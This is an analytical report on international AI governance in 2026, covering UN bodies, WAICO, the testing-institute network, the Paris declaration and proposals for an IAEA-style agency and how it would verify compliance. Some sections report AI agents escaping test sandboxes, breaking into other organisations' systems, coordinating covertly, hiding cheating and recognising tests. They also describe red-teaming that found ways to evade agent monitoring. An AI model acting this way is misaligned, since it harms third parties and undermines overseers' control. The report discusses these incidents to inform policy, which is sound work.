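Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Congress can also hold hearings and attach conditions to spending, as it did to delay the ICANN handover.

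The election cannot make a president join an international body, and a treaty would also need the two-thirds Senate majority that the Law of the Sea convention lacked. The election therefore does little to secure great-power consent before the next president takes office in January 2029. It could still have an indirect effect. If American companies already had to report accidents and open their models to auditors at home, similar international rules would add little to their obligations. American chemical companies accepted limits on CFCs in 1986 partly because they expected domestic rules anyway.

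### The accidents of 2026

The accidents discussed at the UN mostly happened while companies were testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

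OpenAI confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

These were mild shocks compared with the ones that led to agreements. Nobody is known to have died. In the best-documented case, one American company's agents attacked another American company, so the US government could reasonably think it could handle the problem at home. The Australian case crossed a border, as the fallout from Chernobyl did, but on a far smaller scale.

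The accidents also did not change the position of the United States, the most reluctant great power. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in much the same words before and after them. The incident channel is a possible exception, because the United States proposed it about two months after the Hugging Face break-in and it deals with that kind of event. But Trump and Xi were already going to meet that autumn, and the United States and China had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The accidents may have affected the agenda of talks that would have taken place without them.

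Governments also had no draft text ready. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, was still asking for a common definition of an AI incident. In this respect, the accidents of 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. If governments agree on definitions and reporting forms now, these could give them a starting point after a worse accident, as the guidelines written after Three Mile Island did after Chernobyl.

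### What Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked for

Two heads of frontier AI companies told the Council they wanted international rules. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.

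Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, a notification system for serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Bengio wanted a shared system for reporting incidents and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for licensing frontier AI.

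Altman's requests stay within levels 1 to 3. Amodei's verification proposal could reach level 4, and licensing is a level 5 power, though national governments could also issue the licences. All three speakers wanted a system for reporting incidents. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing is the closest thing to one that the two governments have put in writing.

The companies have commercial reasons to support common standards, which would also bind their competitors. Bengio said the race between companies resulted from their own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." A company can slow down by itself, but it risks losing customers and researchers to others that do not. International rules would reduce that risk, but they need the consent of governments, which companies cannot provide.

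### What inspectors could count

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips working together, so a large run should be hard to hide. The time it takes is

t = C / (n × r × u)

where C is the total number of operations, n is the number of chips, r is the top speed of each chip, and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, and the chips would draw over 100 megawatts of power, which is difficult to conceal. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

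This advantage shrinks over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the 1,000 hidden chips could train an equally capable model in about a year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes far more slowly, so the IAEA can keep using its figure of 8 kilograms. An AI treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection.

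| What to check | Nuclear counterpart | What helps inspectors | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Uranium and plutonium | Few manufacturers | A reliable record of where each chip is |
| Data centres | Reactors and enrichment plants | Size and power use | A view of what the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Plant records | Samples they could recompute | Proven, tamper-resistant logs |
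| Dangerous abilities | No close counterpart | Existing model tests | Certainty that a model behaves normally when tested |
| Copies of a model | No close counterpart | Very little | Any way to count them |

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because far fewer countries can make them. But existing controls track them poorly. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Nuclear inspectors could not tell whether a country had a bomb if their estimates of its plutonium were this uncertain.

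Inspectors could ask the operator of a declared data centre to log its work, and could then recompute parts of it to see whether the results match. If 2% of the logged hours belonged to a forbidden run, checking 150 random hours would find at least one forbidden hour about 95% of the time. These checks would not reveal an undeclared data centre. Iraq used undeclared facilities to deceive the IAEA before 1991.

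*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the devices do not exist yet or still need testing against someone determined to cheat.

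### What they could not yet check

Recomputing a training run could expose a company's code and data, some of its most valuable secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI inspections would probably face the same problem, and the two most important countries trust each other very little.

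Tests of finished models have a different weakness, which is that a model that recognises a test can behave better than it would elsewhere. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Bengio told the Council that the agents in that summer's incidents had changed their answers to hide cheating.

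Outside inspectors can find real problems when a company lets them in. Two researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. Because OpenAI had agreed to the tests, they don't show that a government would accept inspection.

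Vadim Kozyulin, who works at a Russian Foreign Ministry academy, told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. These are strong objections to a rule covering all uses of AI, but weaker ones to a limit on very large training runs, which only a few companies can carry out.

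Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, raised a broader objection in July 2026. He told RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He argued that algorithms are so complex that it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone lump it all together and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, with minimum guarantees from the leading companies.

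Grossi's doubts matter because many proposals for AI treat his agency, the IAEA, as the model. But few of the requests at the Security Council involved governing everything at once, and his common criteria are fairly close to Altman's common standards. The IAEA also began with very little to inspect and expanded later. Grossi compared working with AI companies to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, but Rosatom is a Russian state corporation and therefore a poor guide to companies that no government owns.

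### Do private ownership, profit and speed make AI different?

In 1946 governments controlled the dangerous atomic plants, but today private companies build frontier AI. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to make its companies comply, and those companies might know much more about the technology than their regulators. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

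But private companies also made CFCs, planned seabed mines and ran the internet's naming system, so this difference separates AI mainly from the atomic cases. Governments can also control AI companies when they choose to. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the American government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The United States therefore seems able to keep a promise about its companies' models, and its reluctance to make one is the bigger obstacle. Models that companies have already released for anyone to download are harder to control, because no government can recall every copy.

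The commercial value of AI is a more serious problem. CFCs earned their makers modest profits, and those companies could sell substitutes to the same customers. Governments expect AI to increase growth across the economy, and Helberg urged them to see it mainly as an opportunity. The seabed case suggests that such expectations may lead governments to bypass an international body. Industrial countries accepted the seabed authority in the 1990s, when nobody expected to mine soon, and the United States began to bypass it once minerals looked valuable again.

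High expected profits do not always prevent agreement, though. Governments joined the IAEA in the 1950s partly because they hoped to share in the wealth they expected from atomic power. AI offers similar inducements. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe that Hatz reviews, would combine domestic safety rules with wide sharing of AI's benefits and restrictions on supplying chips to countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol brought in China and India with a similar combination of money and trade limits. But the United States supported that protocol from the beginning, and an AI agreement without the United States would have neither the best models nor most of the advanced chips to offer.

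Critics also say that AI changes faster than governments can write treaties. The six successful bodies in the earlier comparison took a median of three and a half years to begin work. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 38 in that time. A limit on computing that negotiators chose at the start would be badly out of date before the first inspection.

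Treaties can adapt if their members allow it, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with its adjustments. A duty to report accidents needs less updating than a limit on computing power. Inspection methods are harder to keep current. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol, and nuclear technology changes far more slowly than AI.

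## AI bodies that advise, convene and set voluntary standards

The AI bodies that governments have set up so far do not carry out inspections, so they avoid the problem of inspection. They report on AI, bring governments together or write voluntary standards, which puts them at levels 1 to 3. Although they require little of governments, by December 2026 none had the support of both leading AI powers, the United States and China.

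### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution adopted without a vote. The panel publishes a yearly report summarising research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and it can also publish shorter briefs. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The panel's mandate excludes military uses. Governments, companies and others discuss its findings at the Dialogue, which meets every year.

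The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, taking no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although its powers had not changed since August 2025, when the United States let the resolution pass without asking for a vote.

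The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed such a panel to Guterres's advisers, so they are not neutral judges of the panel's value. At the Dialogue, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and two other initiatives.

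allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, by Guterres's count. In November the panel added a brief that encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models work worse in many of them and can be less safe.

Both bodies therefore reached the last stage of adoption within a year of their creation, despite American opposition. Like the International Criminal Court, the panel could start because it needed nothing that the United States controlled. Its members, two of whom are American, can read published research without the US government's permission. But they have no right to see companies' unpublished tests, and much of what is publicly known about the accidents of 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose it.

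### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report attempted a shared scientific account of AI before the panel did. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

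About thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers to comment on the drafts. The writers could accept or reject the comments and had final control over the text. Governments approve the members of the UN panel, then leave the text to them. In the IPCC, by contrast, member governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

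A report is faster to produce and harder to dilute when governments don't control its wording, but it is also easier for them to ignore. The American government commented on drafts of the second International AI Safety Report and then declined to back it, but the report came out anyway. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have held up the summary, but if it had eventually agreed to the text, it would have had a harder time disowning the findings.

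The Safety Report deals only with the risks of general-purpose AI and can go into more technical detail, while the UN panel must also cover benefits and social effects. The panel can claim to speak to every government because the General Assembly appointed it. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so agreement between the two reports is not quite independent confirmation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

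Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Serbia, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

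WAICO is outside the UN system, but Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi launched in 2023.

The agreement gives WAICO broad aims but modest functions. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly former Soviet telecommunications authorities, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software. These functions put WAICO at level 3 at most. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

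Members can also hope for practical help. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The IAEA attracted members in much the same way in the 1950s.

WAICO has a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and decides by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those 26, fewer than half of all members, could take a decision even if China voted against it.

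Formally, that is a fair amount of pooling, but how much it matters depends on whether the decisions are binding. If the Council can only recommend standards, its final decisions would score 0.66 × 0.25, or about 0.17, under Hooghe's method, which is lower than the score for a body that needs consensus but makes binding decisions. China will probably have more influence than its vote gives it, because it is the host and founder.

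Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Guo also promised to keep working to get the organisation running, according to the business news service Yicai, so it was not yet operating. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the broadcaster Vesti reported.

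WAICO has thus passed the first stage of adoption, an agreed text, and is working on the second. Whether it can pass the third without the United States depends on its purpose. If it is meant to spread AI skills and systems to poorer countries, the only pivotal state is their main supplier, China, which is a member. The Coal and Steel Community worked without Britain for a similar reason.

But the agreement also includes promises to promote "global governance" and to keep AI safe for all humanity. Judged by those aims, WAICO would remain unadopted even if every signatory ratified, because American companies build the strongest models and it has no authority over them. It could still put some pressure on the US government if many members adopted its technical standards, because American companies would then have to meet those standards to sell in those countries.

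### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States set up the first national AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test frontier models, and other governments followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of such institutes in San Francisco. The founding countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has not joined the network.

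Its members compare test methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, several institutes put the same kinds of questions to one of Meta's Llama models, partly to learn how much small differences in procedure change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. Any international standard or inspection would need this work, because if two governments test the same model and get different results, they need to know whether the model or the method is responsible.

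The network has survived a change of US government, partly by changing its name. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US institute in 2025, and that December the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits the administration's preference for national expertise over global rules.

The network works, and one great power consents to it because it requires almost nothing of its members. Each institute remains under its own government, and the network gives none of them a right to enter a company's offices or see a model before release. They mostly test what companies agree to show them. Any agreement between the two leading powers would eventually need testing methods that both trust, and the network cannot establish those without China.

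### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration on AI safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's version. Unlike the network or WAICO, the declaration has both government and company signatories.

The early lists of signatories differ. Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian prime minister's office, counted six states, ten companies and four research and civil society groups, and said others could still join. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two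 weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The signatories made three commitments:

- To build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- To hold everyone in the industry responsible according to their role. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
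- To share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, responded that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The text supports this criticism, since it sets no shared limit on acceptable risk and no penalty. Companies promise to support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little testing now could keep its promise without allowing more. On incidents, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Safety standards stay with national authorities, so states give up almost no sovereignty.

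Some of the promises are at least easy to check. In a year, anyone will be able to see whether the signatories have opened the public repository of test results they agreed to create.

Signing required little, but the pivotal states still stayed out. Stanciuc notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Two of the leading American AI companies accepted terms that their own government did not. Their signatures have some value because the companies control their models and can give testers access without waiting for Washington. But a company can also drop a voluntary promise when a competitor that never made it pulls ahead.

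As a remedy, Macron argued in a video message to a later summit that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market. That would work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, which made staying outside expensive. France could hardly do it alone, since the European Union makes most of the rules for its common market, and Washington might respond with threats, as it did over the shipping rule in 2025. Britain has a milder plan, to take international AI norms to the G20 during its 2027 presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

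### The framework proposed in Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN jointly hosted the summit Macron addressed, in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres called on governments there to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. He wanted them to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

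Most of Guterres's proposal belongs at level 3. Independent oversight could reach level 4 if the overseers had a right to examine models without the company's consent, but Guterres did not specify who the overseers would be or what they could demand. The proposal has not reached even the first stage of adoption, because there is no text.

A year is short but not impossible. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties in five months, using guidelines that the IAEA had already published. The Paris commitments and the work of the testing institutes could provide a similar starting point here. The larger difficulty is American opposition to global rules, which the framework seems unlikely to change.

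Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, which makes him the kind of advocate that Zaidi and Dafoe recommend for ambitious schemes. But someone else will have to do the negotiating, and the next Secretary-General may not want to start by quarrelling with Washington.

Small states had more specific requests. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a foreign company's AI models in an emergency as a condition of buying them. She also agreed that a company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A government could write both conditions into a contract or a national law without a new international body, though a country as small as Barbados has little bargaining power alone. The summit's Call to Action asked mainly for money to build AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips.

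| Body or proposal | Level | United States | China | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | 1 and 2 | Voted against appointing the panel | Voted in favour | Working |
| International AI Safety Report | 1 | Did not back the second edition | Takes part | Working |
| WAICO | Up to 3 | Outside | Founder and host | Text agreed, ratification begun |
| Testing network | 1, with some work towards 3 | Founding member | Outside | Working |
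| Paris declaration | 3, voluntary | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign | Text agreed |
| Bridgetown framework | 3, perhaps 4 | Opposes global rules | No text to accept yet | Proposal |

### First steps or substitutes

Some people see these bodies as a first step toward stronger ones. Guterres's advisory body took roughly this view in 2024, when it proposed the panel and the Dialogue but no AI agency, and said governments might later need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious. Older cases offer some support for this view. The Financial Stability Forum became a board whose members had to accept reviews, the Vienna convention on ozone led to the Montreal Protocol in two years, and the IAEA's safeguards expanded from covering small reactors to covering whole nuclear industries.

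Others fear that weak bodies take the place of strong ones, because governments can point to them when voters ask what is being done. In 1989 the American government answered calls for climate action by praising the IPCC. The Internet Governance Forum still has no power to make decisions after twenty years.

The history is weaker evidence for either reading than it looks. A weak body displaces a strong one only if governments would otherwise have accepted the strong one. The United States would almost certainly have refused the UN internet council in 2005 even without a forum. Where weak bodies did grow stronger, powerful states chose to strengthen them for their own reasons, as the G20 did with the Financial Stability Forum after the 2008 crash.

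The UN panel and Dialogue are therefore probably not displacing stronger bodies at present, since Washington refuses those already. The testing network poses a greater risk of substituting for them, because the United States takes part in it. After a bad accident, an American government under pressure to do more could cite the network as proof that it was already cooperating.

Separate groups may also unintentionally delay a stronger body. If WAICO and the testing network adopted incompatible test methods or different definitions of an AI incident, governments would have to reconcile them before a common body could begin work.

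More members and renewed mandates would not show whether these bodies are a first stage toward binding rules or a substitute for them. The response to the next serious accident would be a better test. If the bodies are a first stage, governments would probably adopt their definitions and reporting forms and make them compulsory within months. If governments instead ask the panel to study the accident and put it on the agenda of the next Dialogue, the bodies are probably substitutes. A refusal to negotiate by the United States or China that cited one of the bodies as the reason would be especially strong evidence of this.

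Even without an accident, some evidence should be available by Guterres's deadline of November 2027. By then, the framework might contain a duty that goes beyond the Paris declaration, and the testing institutes might have gained a legal right to examine models before release. Comparing subjects within AI would also help. Several of these bodies are working on incident reporting, while none has begun to draft a limit on the size of training runs. If binding rules come first on subjects where the weak bodies have done preparatory work, that would favour the first reading, but only moderately, because governments tend to give weak bodies the easier subjects.

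## AI bodies that would inspect, license or own

None of the AI bodies that governments have founded so far can enter a laboratory, refuse a licence or run a model of its own. Several proposals would create bodies with such powers. Governments proposed the mildest. Researchers wrote most of the others, so no state has yet had to vote on them.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on AI, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a one-page statement with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also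 asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The statement does not describe how such an institution would work, but the last task implies a sequence. Experts would first agree on thresholds, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Someone would test new models against them and report any that crossed one. The institution would then call governments to a meeting, much as the WHO assembles experts when it suspects an international health emergency. Calling such a meeting is level 2, and setting standards is level 3. "Enable verification" might mean publishing test methods or sending inspectors, so whether the body reaches level 4 depends on which is meant. The statement also doesn't specify who would require the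 tests it calls "mandatory".

By signing, these governments promised only to explore the idea. Most have no frontier AI company, so even a strong version would place little burden on them, and it would give them early warning about models that other countries build. Australia's prime minister signed two days before he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a health database. Unlike most signatories, the Netherlands has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines for producing advanced chips.

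Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries, not including the United States or China, had backed a call for global AI oversight by 25 September. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the number at about 30 in early November. Xinhua reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit later that month urged support for an initiative, probably this one, to keep frontier models under human control. The next day Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

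Like this call, the Hague Declaration of 1989 had the support of middle powers but lacked the countries it most needed, in its case the largest emitters. The authority it proposed was never created. This call has a better chance of producing something, because a body that only sets thresholds and convenes governments could start without the United States, as the UN panel did. But the body would have trouble learning that a model had crossed a threshold unless the company that built the model chose to disclose it.

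### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders and Guterres suggested an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but gave little detail. Belfield (2024) tried to supply the detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like the IAEA, his International AI Agency would write safeguards, check that members follow them, and help members use the technology. It would cover only the largest training runs, which he expected at most five to ten companies could afford.

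The agency would grow in five phases:

1. National testing institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments settle common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance from a distance, starting with whether companies have published what they promised and later using cryptographic signals from their chips.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres, perhaps opening randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

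The first two phases have partly happened, but the third has stalled. In Seoul in 2024, governments said they would decide which levels of risk were unacceptable in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

A member would give up some secrecy in the fourth phase and more in the fifth. In return, Belfield proposes access to AI chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced ones only to countries the agency had found compliant. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without safeguards.

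The threat has some force because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. The supply chain is also very narrow. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59, by Belfield's count. He thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns which chips. A later version could also check where the chips are. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a coded query and gets an answer back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km.

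Belfield answers three common objections. The first is that governments disagree about the danger, and he replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence. The second is that software is intangible, but he points out that training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. The third concerns the IAEA, which he considers a success and is therefore willing to copy. His second reply depends on his stated assumption that progress will keep coming mainly from larger training runs. He concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make his proposals much less useful.

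He was also less worried about chip smuggling than later evidence justifies, since in 2024 he could still cite assessments that few smuggled chips were getting through.

### The agency under each condition

The agency is the best known of these proposals and the closest to an existing body, so it is a good one to test in detail.

The agency's largest problem is getting states to consent. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and Belfield himself expects the agency to begin without China because of the wider US-China rivalry, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of spying. An agency of American allies could still do useful work. But no body at level 4 or above in the earlier comparison carried out its full mandate while a pivotal state stayed out, and this agency would be designed to start without China, one of the two pivotal states in AI.

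The offer of chips could attract countries such as Kenya or the United Arab Emirates, but American companies design most of them. The United States would be offering others something it already has, while opening its own laboratories to auditors. The obvious reason for it to accept that is that the same auditors would be inside Chinese data centres, so it would gain little if China did not join.

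Other conditions are harder to judge. Inspectors could count large clusters of chips, though nobody has tried this against someone determined to cheat. The IAEA could leave the nuclear powers' weapons alone because bomb plants and power stations were mostly separate, or at least separable. A single data centre can train a commercial model and run military software on the same day. If governments exempted military computing, a company's most dangerous training run might become a defence project and escape inspection. If they didn't, the agency would be asking for access that no great power has granted.

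#### If Washington and Beijing agree first

Argentina and Brazil, whose military governments had run rival nuclear programmes, offer a useful precedent. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, whose inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Later that year they signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. By then both countries had civilian governments that wanted to end the competition, and neither had nuclear weapons to give up.

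A deal on AI might follow the same order. The two governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident for their planned incident channel. They could then declare their largest data centres to each other, and later let each other's experts check compliance with a limit on training runs. Both governments would have consented, and the United States would get something in return for the secrecy it gave up. Verification would then be the weak point, because each side would want proof that the methods worked before relying on them.

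Even so, a bilateral deal does not have to lead to an international agency. American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missiles for years without international staff. From 1996 to 2002 the two countries worked out with the IAEA how it could verify material from dismantled warheads, but they never used the system. Washington and Beijing would want a wider body mainly if they feared AI laboratories in other countries. They might then present those countries with a finished text, as the superpowers largely did with the non-proliferation treaty, and face the same complaints about unequal status.

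#### If a severe incident comes first

Suppose instead that an AI agent shuts down hospitals in several countries and people die. The agreements reached quickly after earlier shocks went no higher than level 3, so the most likely early result is a duty to report incidents. Inspection would probably take years longer, as it did after Iraq.

The American response to an AI attack would depend heavily on which country's model was used. If an American model caused deaths in the United States, Congress might require outside audits, which would make international audits easier to accept. If Americans traced the attack to a Chinese model, tighter chip controls look more likely than a joint agency. Blame for Covid-19 similarly helped drive the United States out of the WHO.

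| Condition | December 2026 | After a US-China agreement | After a severe incident alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal states consent | Missing | Met for what the two have agreed | Depends on who is hurt and who gets the blame |
| They lose little relative to their gain | Missing for the United States | Possible, since each sees into the other's laboratories | The gain looks larger, the loss is unchanged |
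| Inspectors have something to count | Partly | Partly, with more reason to pay for trials | Partly |
| Military work stays separate | Unknown | The two would have to settle it | Unknown |
| A text is ready | Outline only | A bilateral text to extend | Test methods, perhaps reporting forms |
| Prospect for inspections | Poor | Fair, over several years | Poor at first, better for reporting |

The two events would help most if the agreement were already in place when the shock came, because governments could then extend rules that both powers knew how to apply.

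### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would assess governments and leave companies to national regulators. It would set minimum standards, examine whether a country's laws and regulator met them, and certify the country if they did. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chain contained AI from an uncertified country, and might refuse to sell chips to that country. A member that did not enforce these trade rules could lose its own certificate.

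The model for certifying countries comes from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with those countries. Belfield considers the difference between certifying countries and inspecting companies a matter of degree, since an agency could do some of both.

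Certification would require states to reveal less than inspection would. International assessors would read laws and interview regulators, and only the national regulator would see a company's code. States would instead give up freedom of action, because a government that wanted looser rules than its neighbours could lose access to their markets. The scheme is at level 5 because it includes the power to punish states through trade. It covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier to accept but leaves open the same route into defence projects.

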